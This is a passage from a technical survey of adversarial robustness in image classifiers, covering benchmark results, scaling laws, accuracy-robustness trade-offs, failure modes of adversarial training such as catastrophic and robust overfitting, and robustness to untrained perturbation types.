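| CIFAR-10 | 50 million generated images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 million generated images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | The 2024 model with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 million generated images (2023) | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
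| CIFAR-100 | The 2023 model with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but has 100 classes instead of ten. Even the best model on CIFAR-100 classifies fewer than half of the attacked images correctly.

The MeanSparse rows show why a score is only an upper bound. Developers add MeanSparse to a network after training to flatten small variations in the network's internal values around their mean. Under AutoAttack, adding it to the leading CIFAR-10 model seems to raise robust accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. When testers used the self-adjusting PGD with BPDA to get a gradient through the flattening, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, which is lower than for the same network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100. The entries are unflagged on both leaderboards, so the automatic warning missed the problem.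 A plain network's stable-looking score could also fall later, but many people have attacked such networks without getting much below AutoAttack's result.

For a few models, robust accuracy is known almost exactly because a certificate gives a lower bound and an attack gives an upper bound. One CIFAR-10 network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

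There is less evidence for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. When Croce and colleagues described the benchmark, it listed 63 CIFAR-10 models under the max norm and only six ImageNet models. ImageNet models are also tested with a smaller perturbation budget, so their scores are higher than they would be under the CIFAR budget. An early adversarially trained ImageNet network had 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images, while its reported robust accuracy was 33.38%. Transformers have since taken the top places on the ImageNet leaderboard, according to Wu and colleagues.

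The same team has reported higher scores on both CIFAR datasets than any plain adversarially trained network in the table. On CIFAR-10, their largest vision transformer reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it reached 44.07% under AutoAttack and 82.45% clean accuracy. Neither result was on the leaderboards in April 2026. Wu and colleagues report a gain of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 over an older record of 71.07%, but the gain over the 2024 model is about 1.3 points. *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds that robust models have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, especially on CIFAR-100.

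### How far more computing power can go

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 30 points between 2017 and 2024, largely because developers trained bigger networks on more generated images. To find out how much further it could rise, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

Bartoldson's team trained eight networks of the same general design, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of the generators, of varying quality. The team measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical measure of how far the generated images differ from real ones, where zero means no measurable difference. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst generator to 1.65 for the best. Each network was meant to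 see each image only once, so that the effect of extra data would be clear. All runs followed the TRADES recipe of Wang and colleagues.

Their main formula for the loss is

*L* = *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of images. *A*, *B*, *E* and the exponents are constants that they fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as developers add parameters and images, while *E* stays. Better images lower both *B* and *E*, which the full formula captures by multiplying each of them by a power of (1 + FID). The team fitted the basic constants on 40 runs with the best generator and the effect of quality on runs with three others. The formula then predicted the results for two generators that they had left out of the fit.

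They also tried two alternatives. One takes the lowest loss at each level of computing power and fits a power law to those points. The other allows poor images to stop helping once there are enough of them, which was necessary to fit the worst generator.

According to the laws, when image quality is high, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computing power should go towards a network about nine times larger and about eleven times as many images. By this rule, the previous record holder was too big for the computing power used to train it. With no more computing power, a network less than a third of its size scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the record holder. Scaling up further produced the 73.71% model.

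For perfect images and unlimited parameters and data, the formula gives a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that is impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times the computation used to train their best model, and that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

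The predicted ceiling depends partly on the formula used. A formula with a constant term *E* always has a floor on the loss, and the experiments stop far short of it. The simple power law has no floor. For one generator, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while the other two formulas have a floor of about 0.55 for the same kind of images. All three agree closely over the range the team tested, so the tests can't establish how low the loss can eventually go.

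Later results fit the prediction of slow progress. Wu and colleagues got 71.31% from a small transformer after 2,000 passes through the data, and needed a larger one and 10,000 passes to reach 74.97%. This is a loose check, because their networks have a different design from those used to derive the scaling laws. Two years after the 2024 paper appeared, its model still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

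### Images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson's team suspected that some of the remaining errors were not really errors. The min-max objective relies on the original label still fitting the altered image. To check whether it did, the team examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images, out of 10,000, that AutoAttack had altered so that their best model misclassified them.

Three people and GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, labelled the altered images. The people were right about 64% of the time and GPT-4 44%. The people then labelled the original images and scored about 25 percentage points higher. If people would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the attacked model classified correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling laws.

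The team called an altered image valid if at least two of its four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the alteration had produced a recognisable object of another class, and most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model. The rest showed no clear object. For example, one image of a horse no longer looked like a horse to its raters, although the benchmark's label was still "horse".

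Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. So about 7% of the test images may be unfair tests, but the model still scores 17 points below the human estimate on the rest.

The human figure of 90.46% is rough, and all three raters belonged to the research team. The images were altered to fool one particular network, not people, so the figure does not measure how robust human vision is under attack. The ceiling comes from a curve fitted to many networks, so the two numbers may be close partly by luck. A benchmark that dropped the 727 images would have a similar problem, because an attack on a different network would spoil different images.

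### Explaining the gap that remains

A photograph of a dog lies very close to images that an ordinary network confidently labels as a cat, a truck or anything else. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that this is because the set of images a network labels as a cat is enormous. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9.

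They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the samples in one direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 9/3, or 3. If almost all the variation is in one direction, it is close to 1.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so the ratio can be at most 3,072. It is about 10 for real photographs of a given class, but about 3,060 for the images that an ordinary network with no robustness confidently assigns to a class. The network's "cat" set extends in nearly every direction in the space of images, and typical samples from it look like noise. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently labels exponentially more images as cats than people would. This mismatch is called exponential misalignment.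 CLIP, a model that matches images to text, shows the same pattern on larger images. Its ratio exceeds 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, whether the text describes a bedroom or is a string of random letters.

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have smaller manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found that the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The most robust had ratios of about 250, still 25 times that of real photographs. Random images also lay further from the manifolds with fewer dimensions. In the most robust networks, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes looked like recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

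A toy model gives a reason for the link between dimension and distance. If the manifold is an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions inside a space of *D*, the expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²,

where *R* is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term shrinks steadily as *d* grows. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance drops from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for one that fills every dimension. Even 50 is much further than an attacker can go, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values by the full budget of 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The toy model therefore explains the direction of the effect but not why such small changes are enough.

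Another weakness is the fixed threshold of 0.9. Ordinary networks often give correct answers with 95% confidence or more, while robust ones typically give 60% to 70%. Croce and colleagues also found that most networks trained under the max norm are underconfident. Images given a probability above 0.9 are therefore rare for a robust network and common for an ordinary one, which may account for some of the difference in dimension.

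The other explanations in the literature are older, and researchers have not agreed on any of them:

- Goodfellow and colleagues' account, in which many small changes add up because networks are nearly linear, doesn't explain why many-step attacks beat one-step ones. Salvatore and colleagues make this objection.
- In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the correct label. On this view an adversarial example changes a genuine clue.
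- Several theorists have argued that adversarial examples are unavoidable in spaces with very many dimensions. Since the number of pixels is fixed, this would leave developers with little to do, whereas a network's own manifold can shrink with training.
- In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues proved, for a simplified statistical model, that learning to be robust takes more data than learning to be accurate. The extra requirement grows at least with the square root of the number of input values. Going from CIFAR-10 images to ones with 150,528 values would raise it about sevenfold.

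The leaderboards give the most direct evidence of the need for data. Two CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench come from the same 2020 paper and use networks of the same size. The one trained without extra data reached 57.14% robust accuracy, and the one trained with it 65.87%. Generated images have since raised robust accuracy further. But data alone doesn't close the gap, because under the scaling laws a network of fixed size stops improving however many images it gets.

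Salvatore's team regard the two accounts as compatible, because training on more images of real-looking cats should narrow the range of images a network classifies as cats. They measured finished networks whose developers hadn't tried to reduce the dimension, so their evidence can't yet show that the dimension itself affects robustness. Training a network to have low-dimensional manifolds, with the amount of data held constant, would show whether low dimension causes robustness or only accompanies it.

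## What adversarial training costs, and how the training goes wrong

An adversarially trained network usually gets more unaltered images wrong than an ordinary network of the same design. *VanillaBench* puts the average gap, at the usual max-norm budgets, at 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons use a similar ordinary network because no figure existed for the exact design. For the ten models with exact matches, the CIFAR-100 gap is 14 points. The true gap may be larger, since many of the robust networks were trained on millions of extra images and the ordinary ones were not. If the weapons classifier lost 8 points, it would make 8 more mistakes on every 100 ordinary photographs, even if nobody attacked it.

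### The argument that accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some of this loss may be unavoidable, however much data and computing power developers have. Their argument rests on an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature. Suppose the task has these features:

- One strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.
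- A hundred weak features, each a random number with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.2 in the direction of the label.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 58% of the time. But the average of all hundred has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1, so it has the wrong sign only when it falls more than two standard deviations below its mean. A classifier that uses the average is therefore right 97.7% of the time, which is more accurate than using the strong feature.

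An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.4 can move each weak feature that far away from the label. This shifts the mean of their average from 0.2 to −0.2, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The strong feature can only move from 1 to 0.6, or from −1 to −0.6, so its sign stays the same and a classifier that uses only that feature still gets 95%.

Combining the strong feature with the weak ones doesn't solve the problem. The most accurate classifier possible on unaltered inputs weights each feature by the evidence it provides. It is right 99.2% of the time without an attacker and 9.8% of the time with one.

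Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If a classifier gets a share δ of unaltered inputs wrong, and the strong feature is right with probability *p*, its robust accuracy is at most δ*p*/(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.95 that is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The limit holds when the budget is at least twice the mean of the weak features. An attacker with that budget can make the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label, so relying on them improves accuracy on unaltered inputs but reduces it under attack. More training data can't raise the limit, because it follows from the task itself.

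Adversarial training ends up relying only on the strong feature. Each weak feature leans towards the label by only 0.2, which is less than the perturbation budget, so training reduces its weight to zero, as it does for the linear classifier.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing budgets. Clean accuracy fell from 92.20% with ordinary training to 89.64% at a budget of 2, 86.54% at 4 and 79.57% at 8. Mixing unaltered photographs into the training at a budget of 8 raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. When there is little training data, adversarial training can instead raise clean accuracy. It did so with small sets of handwritten digits, probably because the altered images served as extra examples.

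These results are what the theory predicts, but a flaw in the training method would produce the same pattern.

### The reply that the conflict is not inherent

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image datasets don't resemble the artificial task. They measured the max-norm distance from each training image to the nearest one of a different class. The smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual budget is 0.031. Even the two closest images from different classes therefore differ by 54 out of 255 in at least one pixel value. In all four datasets they examined, the smallest distance was at least three times the budget, after they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images in two of them.

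If classes are that far apart, a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. One such classifier gives every input the label of the nearest class. An attacker who starts from a photograph of a cat can move it by at most 0.031, so the altered photograph is still within 0.031 of the cats and at least 0.181 from everything else, and the classifier still labels it "cat". The proof doesn't apply to the task that Tsipras and colleagues invented, because its classes overlap.

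Such a classifier depends on the full set of possible cat pictures, and developers have only a sample. The proof shows that the classifier exists but not how to find it. It also assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label, but people misread hundreds of the altered CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson's team showed them. Some loss may be unavoidable, then, on images that people can barely recognise.

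To see why real networks fall short, Yang and colleagues compared performance on training and test images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images. Under a ten-step attack, the figures were 93.45% and 43.51%. Much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, improved generalisation. On photographs of house numbers, it raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES model from 54.37% to 62.41% and its clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%, close to the ordinary network's 96.66%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. A ten-step attack is also a fairly weak test.

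Later results mostly support Yang's side, because developers have raised both kinds of accuracy at once by adding data. RobustBench lists four CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, WideResNet-70-16, whose developers used different numbers of generated images:

| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
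| 100 million (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million, better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The recipes differ in other ways, so the images don't account for the whole improvement. But clean accuracy rose by 8 points while robust accuracy rose by 14, which could not have happened if the conflict between them were as severe as in the artificial task.

### What newer training methods recover

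Changes to the training method alone have recovered much less. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that a network classifies correctly but that an attacker could make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget. Altering these images less during training improved the network's clean accuracy and hardly affected its robustness, so their method uses a smaller budget for them. The method also takes two randomly cropped or flipped versions of an image, alters each one adversarially and blends the results. An added loss term trains the network to give the blend the average of its scores for the two unaltered versions.

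On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 (a small, widely used network), this raised clean accuracy from 82.92% under the plain min-max objective to 83.69%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. A ResNet-18 trained without adversarial examples has a clean accuracy of about 93%, so the method recovered less than a tenth of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

Wang, Ye and colleagues also compared their method with older ones that include the field's standard refinements, on a similar network:

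| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max objective with averaged parameters | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| RPAT (2025) | 82.27% | 50.75% |
| Robust Alignment (2026) | 82.76% | 51.65% |

Three generations of new methods have raised robust accuracy by less than two points over the simplest entry, and all three have lower clean accuracy.

An operator can also combine two networks. MixedNUTS, a 2024 entry on RobustBench, mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one trained on 50 million generated images. It reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. That is about two points more clean accuracy and one point less robust accuracy than the last network in the first table, but the operator has to run two large networks for every photograph.

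### Computing time and generated images

In ordinary training, each image needs one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for updating the parameters. Adversarial training needs another forward and backward pass for each step of its search for an adversarial example. One-step training therefore takes two pairs of passes per image, seven-step training takes eight, and ten-step training takes eleven.

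Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) report in *Fast is better than free* that the original seven-step training on CIFAR-10 took about 80 hours. They cut this to 69 minutes with a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. Those techniques also speed up ordinary training, so adversarial training is still several times slower than ordinary training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods using the same network and settings. On CIFAR-10, multi-step training took 6,954 seconds and the basic one-step method took 1,996. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, multi-step training took almost eight hours.

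Training on generated images takes far more computation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an ordinary run of 100 epochs processes 5 million images, with one forward and one backward pass for each. Using each of 50 million generated images just once, with a ten-step search, would take 550 million pairs of passes, or 110 times as many. With the 300 million images used to train the leading CIFAR-10 network, the factor would be 660. The networks are also larger, so each pass takes more computation. Training and running the generator adds still more, since a diffusion model takes many steps to produce each image.

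The extra images may improve robustness less than the scores suggest. Pan and Yao ban them from their benchmark, citing their earlier finding that very large generated datasets can resemble the test images closely enough to inflate robustness scores. If this has happened on RobustBench, part of the improvement in its table would not carry over to other kinds of photographs.

### Catastrophic overfitting

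Most of the computation goes into the search, so the obvious way to reduce it is to train with one step instead of seven. But a network trained this way can gain robustness for a while and then, within a short stretch of training, lose all resistance to multi-step attacks. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) records one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. Around the 13th pass through the data, test accuracy under a ten-step attack suddenly dropped, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped on both training and test images. The jump on test images shows that the network had learned to defeat the one-step search, a form of gradient masking, rather than memorised its training images. The loss can peak inside the budget, where a single full-sized step overshoots it.

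Wong and colleagues found that the starting point of the step makes a large difference. They trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each one with 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts:

| Search during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
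| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Both collapses happened when the search always went to the edge of the budget. One step of 8 from the original image changes nearly every pixel value by exactly 8. So does a step of 16 from a random start, because even a pixel value that starts 8 below its original ends up 8 above it, and the projection brings any that overshoot back to that limit. The network then trains only on the most extreme alterations. With a random start and a step of 8, half the pixel values finish inside the range. The collapsed networks had normal or slightly better clean accuracy, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy, or tested only with a one-step attack, would have noticed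 nothing.

A random start reduces the risk but does not remove it. When Pan and Yao trained models with this method using three random seeds, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. ELLE, a method that penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. ELLE would produce those figures if two of its three runs reached about 47% and the third collapsed to about 3%.

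Researchers have proposed several other remedies:

- **Checking during training.** Developers run a multi-step attack on a few images from time to time and keep the last version of the network from before the collapse. This rescues some robustness, but the network is undertrained, as the low clean accuracy in the table shows.
- **Aligning the gradients.** GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), adds a penalty when the gradient at an image points in a different direction from the gradient at a nearby point. This keeps the loss close to linear, so that a single step finds a strong attack. It prevented the collapse at larger budgets too, but made training about three times slower than plain one-step training. In Pan and Yao's tests it reached 47.99% under AutoAttack in 5,612 seconds, which is most of the time that multi-step training takes.
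- **Adding more noise.** N-FGSM draws its random start from a range wider than the budget. It reached 47.77% in 1,941 seconds, so it costs almost nothing extra.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that N-FGSM reached 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 at the smallest budget, close to the 23.78% of ten-step training. At the largest budget, N-FGSM's accuracy fell to 0.00%. A variant that also penalises abnormal adversarial examples kept 3.46%, and ten-step training kept 4.13%, so none of the methods gave useful protection at that budget.

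The best one-step methods now come close to multi-step training at the standard budget. Pan and Yao measured 49.99% for their own method, LIET, and 49.89% for FGSM-PGI, which starts each search from gradients saved earlier in training. Multi-step training with averaged parameters reached 50.49% but took more than two and a half times as long. These rankings don't always hold on other data. NuAT scored 50.10% on CIFAR-10, ahead of LIET and FGSM-PGI, but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100. Developers who adopt a one-step method therefore have to test it with a multi-step attack on their own data, preferably over several runs.

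### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower failure of its own. Developers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can afford, because test accuracy rarely suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on altered training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, and found it on every dataset they tried:

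| Dataset | Budget (max norm) | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The decline also appeared with Euclidean limits on the perturbations, with smoother learning-rate schedules, and at every network width tested. Wider networks still had higher robust accuracy, so excess network size alone doesn't explain the decline.

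The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Choosing the stopping point using the test images would inflate the measured accuracy, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on those. A small network trained this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on the test set.

Early stopping also changes the comparison between TRADES and the plain min-max objective. TRADES got its reported 56.6% from a version of the network saved before the decline, and fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues let it train to the end. With the same network design and 20-step attack, the plain objective reached 57.7% when they stopped it at its best point. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage in 2019 therefore came from when its developers stopped training. The two are also close under AutoAttack, where RobustBench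 lists an early-stopped network by Rice's team at 53.42% and TRADES at 53.08%, though the Rice network is larger.

Rice and colleagues then tried the usual methods for reducing overfitting on the small network, training it to the end each time. Penalties on large parameters left robust accuracy at 44.8% or 47.0%, depending on the penalty. Blanking out a square in each training image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Only extra data beat early stopping. With 500,000 more images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the network peaked at 59.8%. Its accuracy still swung widely from one pass through the training data to the next, so developers had to choose carefully when to stop.

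Averaging has since become a common alternative. Developers keep a running average of the parameters during training and use it as the final network, which smooths out late changes. In Pan and Yao's tests, this raised the accuracy of multi-step training under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% and added about 1% to computing time, but clean accuracy fell from 85.35% to 82.36%. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) describes a newer method that leaves only a minimal gap between the best and final versions of the network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.40 points higher than the best of four older methods on CIFAR-10, and 1.96 points higher on CIFAR-100. These methods stop the decline but don't raise the peak much.

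### Uneven protection across classes

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. In 2021 Xu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class. The network's clean accuracy was 93% on cars but 65% on cats, and its robust accuracy under PGD at a budget of 8 was 67% on cars but 17% on cats. They found no comparable disparity in ordinary networks on unaltered images, so adversarial training had created or greatly widened the gap.

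A likely reason is that cats look like dogs and other animals in the dataset, while cars resemble fewer things. If two classes lie close together, a small alteration is enough to move an image from one to the other. Pistols and toy pistols also look alike, so the weapons classifier might be least robust on the pair of classes that the gun seller wants it to confuse. An operator would have to measure robust accuracy for each class to see this. Yang and colleagues add that a classifier can fail almost completely on a rare class without much effect on the average.

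Developers can give the worst-protected classes more weight in the loss, or a larger budget during training, as Xu and colleagues proposed.

### Leakage about the training data

Adversarial training can also make a model reveal more about the images it learned from. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a particular photograph tries to find out whether it was in the training set. This matters if, for instance, the weapons classifier learned from confidential police photographs.

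The gap between training and test performance can let an attacker infer whether a photograph was in the training set. Yang's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted a ten-step attack on 93.45% of training images and 43.51% of test images. An attacker could run the same ten-step attack on a photograph and guess that it was in the training set if the network still classified it correctly. With equal numbers of training and other photographs, the guess would be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess. For the ordinarily trained network, guessing from whether it classifies the unaltered photograph correctly would be right only 53% of the time.

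In a 2019 paper, Song, Shokri and Mittal tested how well an attacker could tell whether an image had been used to train a model. They measured the attacker's advantage, the share of training images correctly identified minus the share of other images wrongly identified as training images. Adversarially trained and other robust models increased this advantage by up to 4.5 times compared with undefended models.

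The leak shrinks when the network generalises better. For Yang's strongest TRADES model on CIFAR-10, dropout cut the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 42.65 points to 26.49, which would lower the same guess's success rate from 71% to 63%. For plain adversarial training on a version of ImageNet with only a few broad classes and a much smaller perturbation budget, the gap was 8.23 points, and the guess would be right 54% of the time.

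## Attacks that differ from the ones trained against

Robust accuracy is measured against attacks that keep to one norm and one budget, but the gun seller can also alter the photograph more heavily, change a few pixels a lot, tilt the picture or cover part of it. Adversarial training against small max-norm changes protects much less against these alterations, and sometimes hardly at all.

### What a max-norm model resists

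Besides the max norm and the Euclidean norm, researchers often use the sum norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. These norms allow quite different changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a max-norm budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, for a total of about 96, but none by more than 0.031. A sum-norm budget of 12 allows only an eighth of that total, but the attacker can change 12 values from 0 to 1.

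Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained each CIFAR-10 network against one kind of image change and attacked it with others. Max-norm changes were limited to 4 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, and sum-norm changes to a total of about 7.8 on the 0 to 1 scale. The spatial attack rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels.

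| Trained against | Clean accuracy | Max norm | Sum norm | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Max norm | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| Sum norm | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | not tested |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | not tested | 82.5% |

The network trained on max-norm changes was hardly better than an ordinary one at recognising rotated images, and the network trained on rotations had no resistance to max-norm changes.

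A network trained against max-norm attacks can still fail against Euclidean ones. On handwritten digits, a network trained with a max-norm budget of 0.3 classified 91.1% of images correctly under max-norm attacks but only 11.3% under Euclidean attacks with a budget of 2. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned filters that ignore any pixel value below about 0.3. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of 0, so a max-norm attacker can't raise them past that threshold. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 2 can raise 16 of them to 0.5. A max-norm attacker with a larger budget could also pass the threshold, so the protection doesn't extend far beyond the training budget.

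*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports that on CIFAR-10, one training recipe that uses max-norm and sum-norm changes but no Euclidean ones produced networks with 67.5% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and 25.5% at 1.5. The changes at 0.5 are so small that training on the other two norms mostly covers them, but this no longer holds at 1.5.

Jiang and Singh also attacked larger CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of change that none of them had met in training:

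| Attack | Max-norm network | Euclidean network | Sum-norm network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, changed strongly | 55.5% | 67.5% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 44.7% | 48.7% | 41.4% |
| Snow | 32.9% | 26.1% | 22.9% |
| Gabor noise (striped patterns) | 53.8% | 44.1% | 40.5% |
| Elastic warping | 56.6% | 53.2% | 48.9% |
| Changes to the JPEG compression | 33.4% | 45.4% | 48.4% |
| Worst of the six for each image | 19.1% | 16.2% | 12.8% |

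Some robustness carries over to other attacks. The max-norm network's accuracy averaged 46.2% across the six attacks, but fell to 19.1% when the attacker could pick whichever attack worked on each image. It also did worst of the three networks when the attacker changed only a few pixels.

The few-pixel row gives a rough idea of how robust these networks would be to an adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker that covers part of an object. Both attacks can change a limited number of pixels by any amount, but a patch covers neighbouring pixels and usually many more of them, so it may well be harder to resist.

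A larger test gave a similar result. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Against the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Why resistance to one change can weaken resistance to another

Developers might hope to fix this by training on every kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this can't always work, using the artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues had invented. In the version with numbers given earlier, one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and a hundred weak features each lean towards the label by 0.2. Two simple classifiers have opposite weaknesses:

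- A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time when the attacker can change every feature by 0.4. With a sum-norm budget of 2, the attacker can move the strong feature from 1 to −1, and accuracy falls to zero.
- A classifier that averages the weak features has 2.3% accuracy against the max-norm attacker. A sum-norm budget of 2, spread over a hundred features, shifts their average by only 0.02, so accuracy falls only from 97.7% to 96.4%.

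No classifier can do well against both attackers. When the correct label is +1, the max-norm attacker can lower every weak feature by 0.4, so that the weak features lean towards −1 while the strong feature still equals +1 in 95% of cases. When the correct label is −1, the sum-norm attacker can flip the strong feature, so that it equals +1 in 95% of cases while the weak features still lean towards −1. The two attacks produce inputs with the same distribution but opposite correct labels. A classifier that labels some share of these inputs +1 is right on that share in the first case and wrong on it in the second, so its average accuracy against the two attackers can't exceed 50%, which it could reach by always giving the same answer.

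Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for rotations and shifts. If the features form a grid, an attacker who can shift the image by up to 3 pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier that ignores all these positions resists the shift but loses the one feature that max-norm changes can't override.

The conflict is milder in real images. If a single CIFAR-10 network could match the specialists in the first table, it would keep 66.2% accuracy against an attacker who chooses between max-norm and sum-norm changes for each image. The best network Tramèr and Boneh trained on both reached 61.1%. For max-norm changes and rotations, the best possible figure was 71.0% and they reached 65.7%. Part of the gap may come from imperfect training, since their networks classified every training image correctly but did not generalise as well.

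On handwritten digits the gap was larger, partly because of gradient masking. A network trained on all three norms had 52.4% accuracy against an attacker who could choose among them, while networks trained on a single norm had at least 71.8% against that norm. Because the network trained on all three ignored pixel values below about 0.3, the gradient-based searches for sum-norm and Euclidean changes failed during training, and only attacks that use no gradients exposed the weakness.

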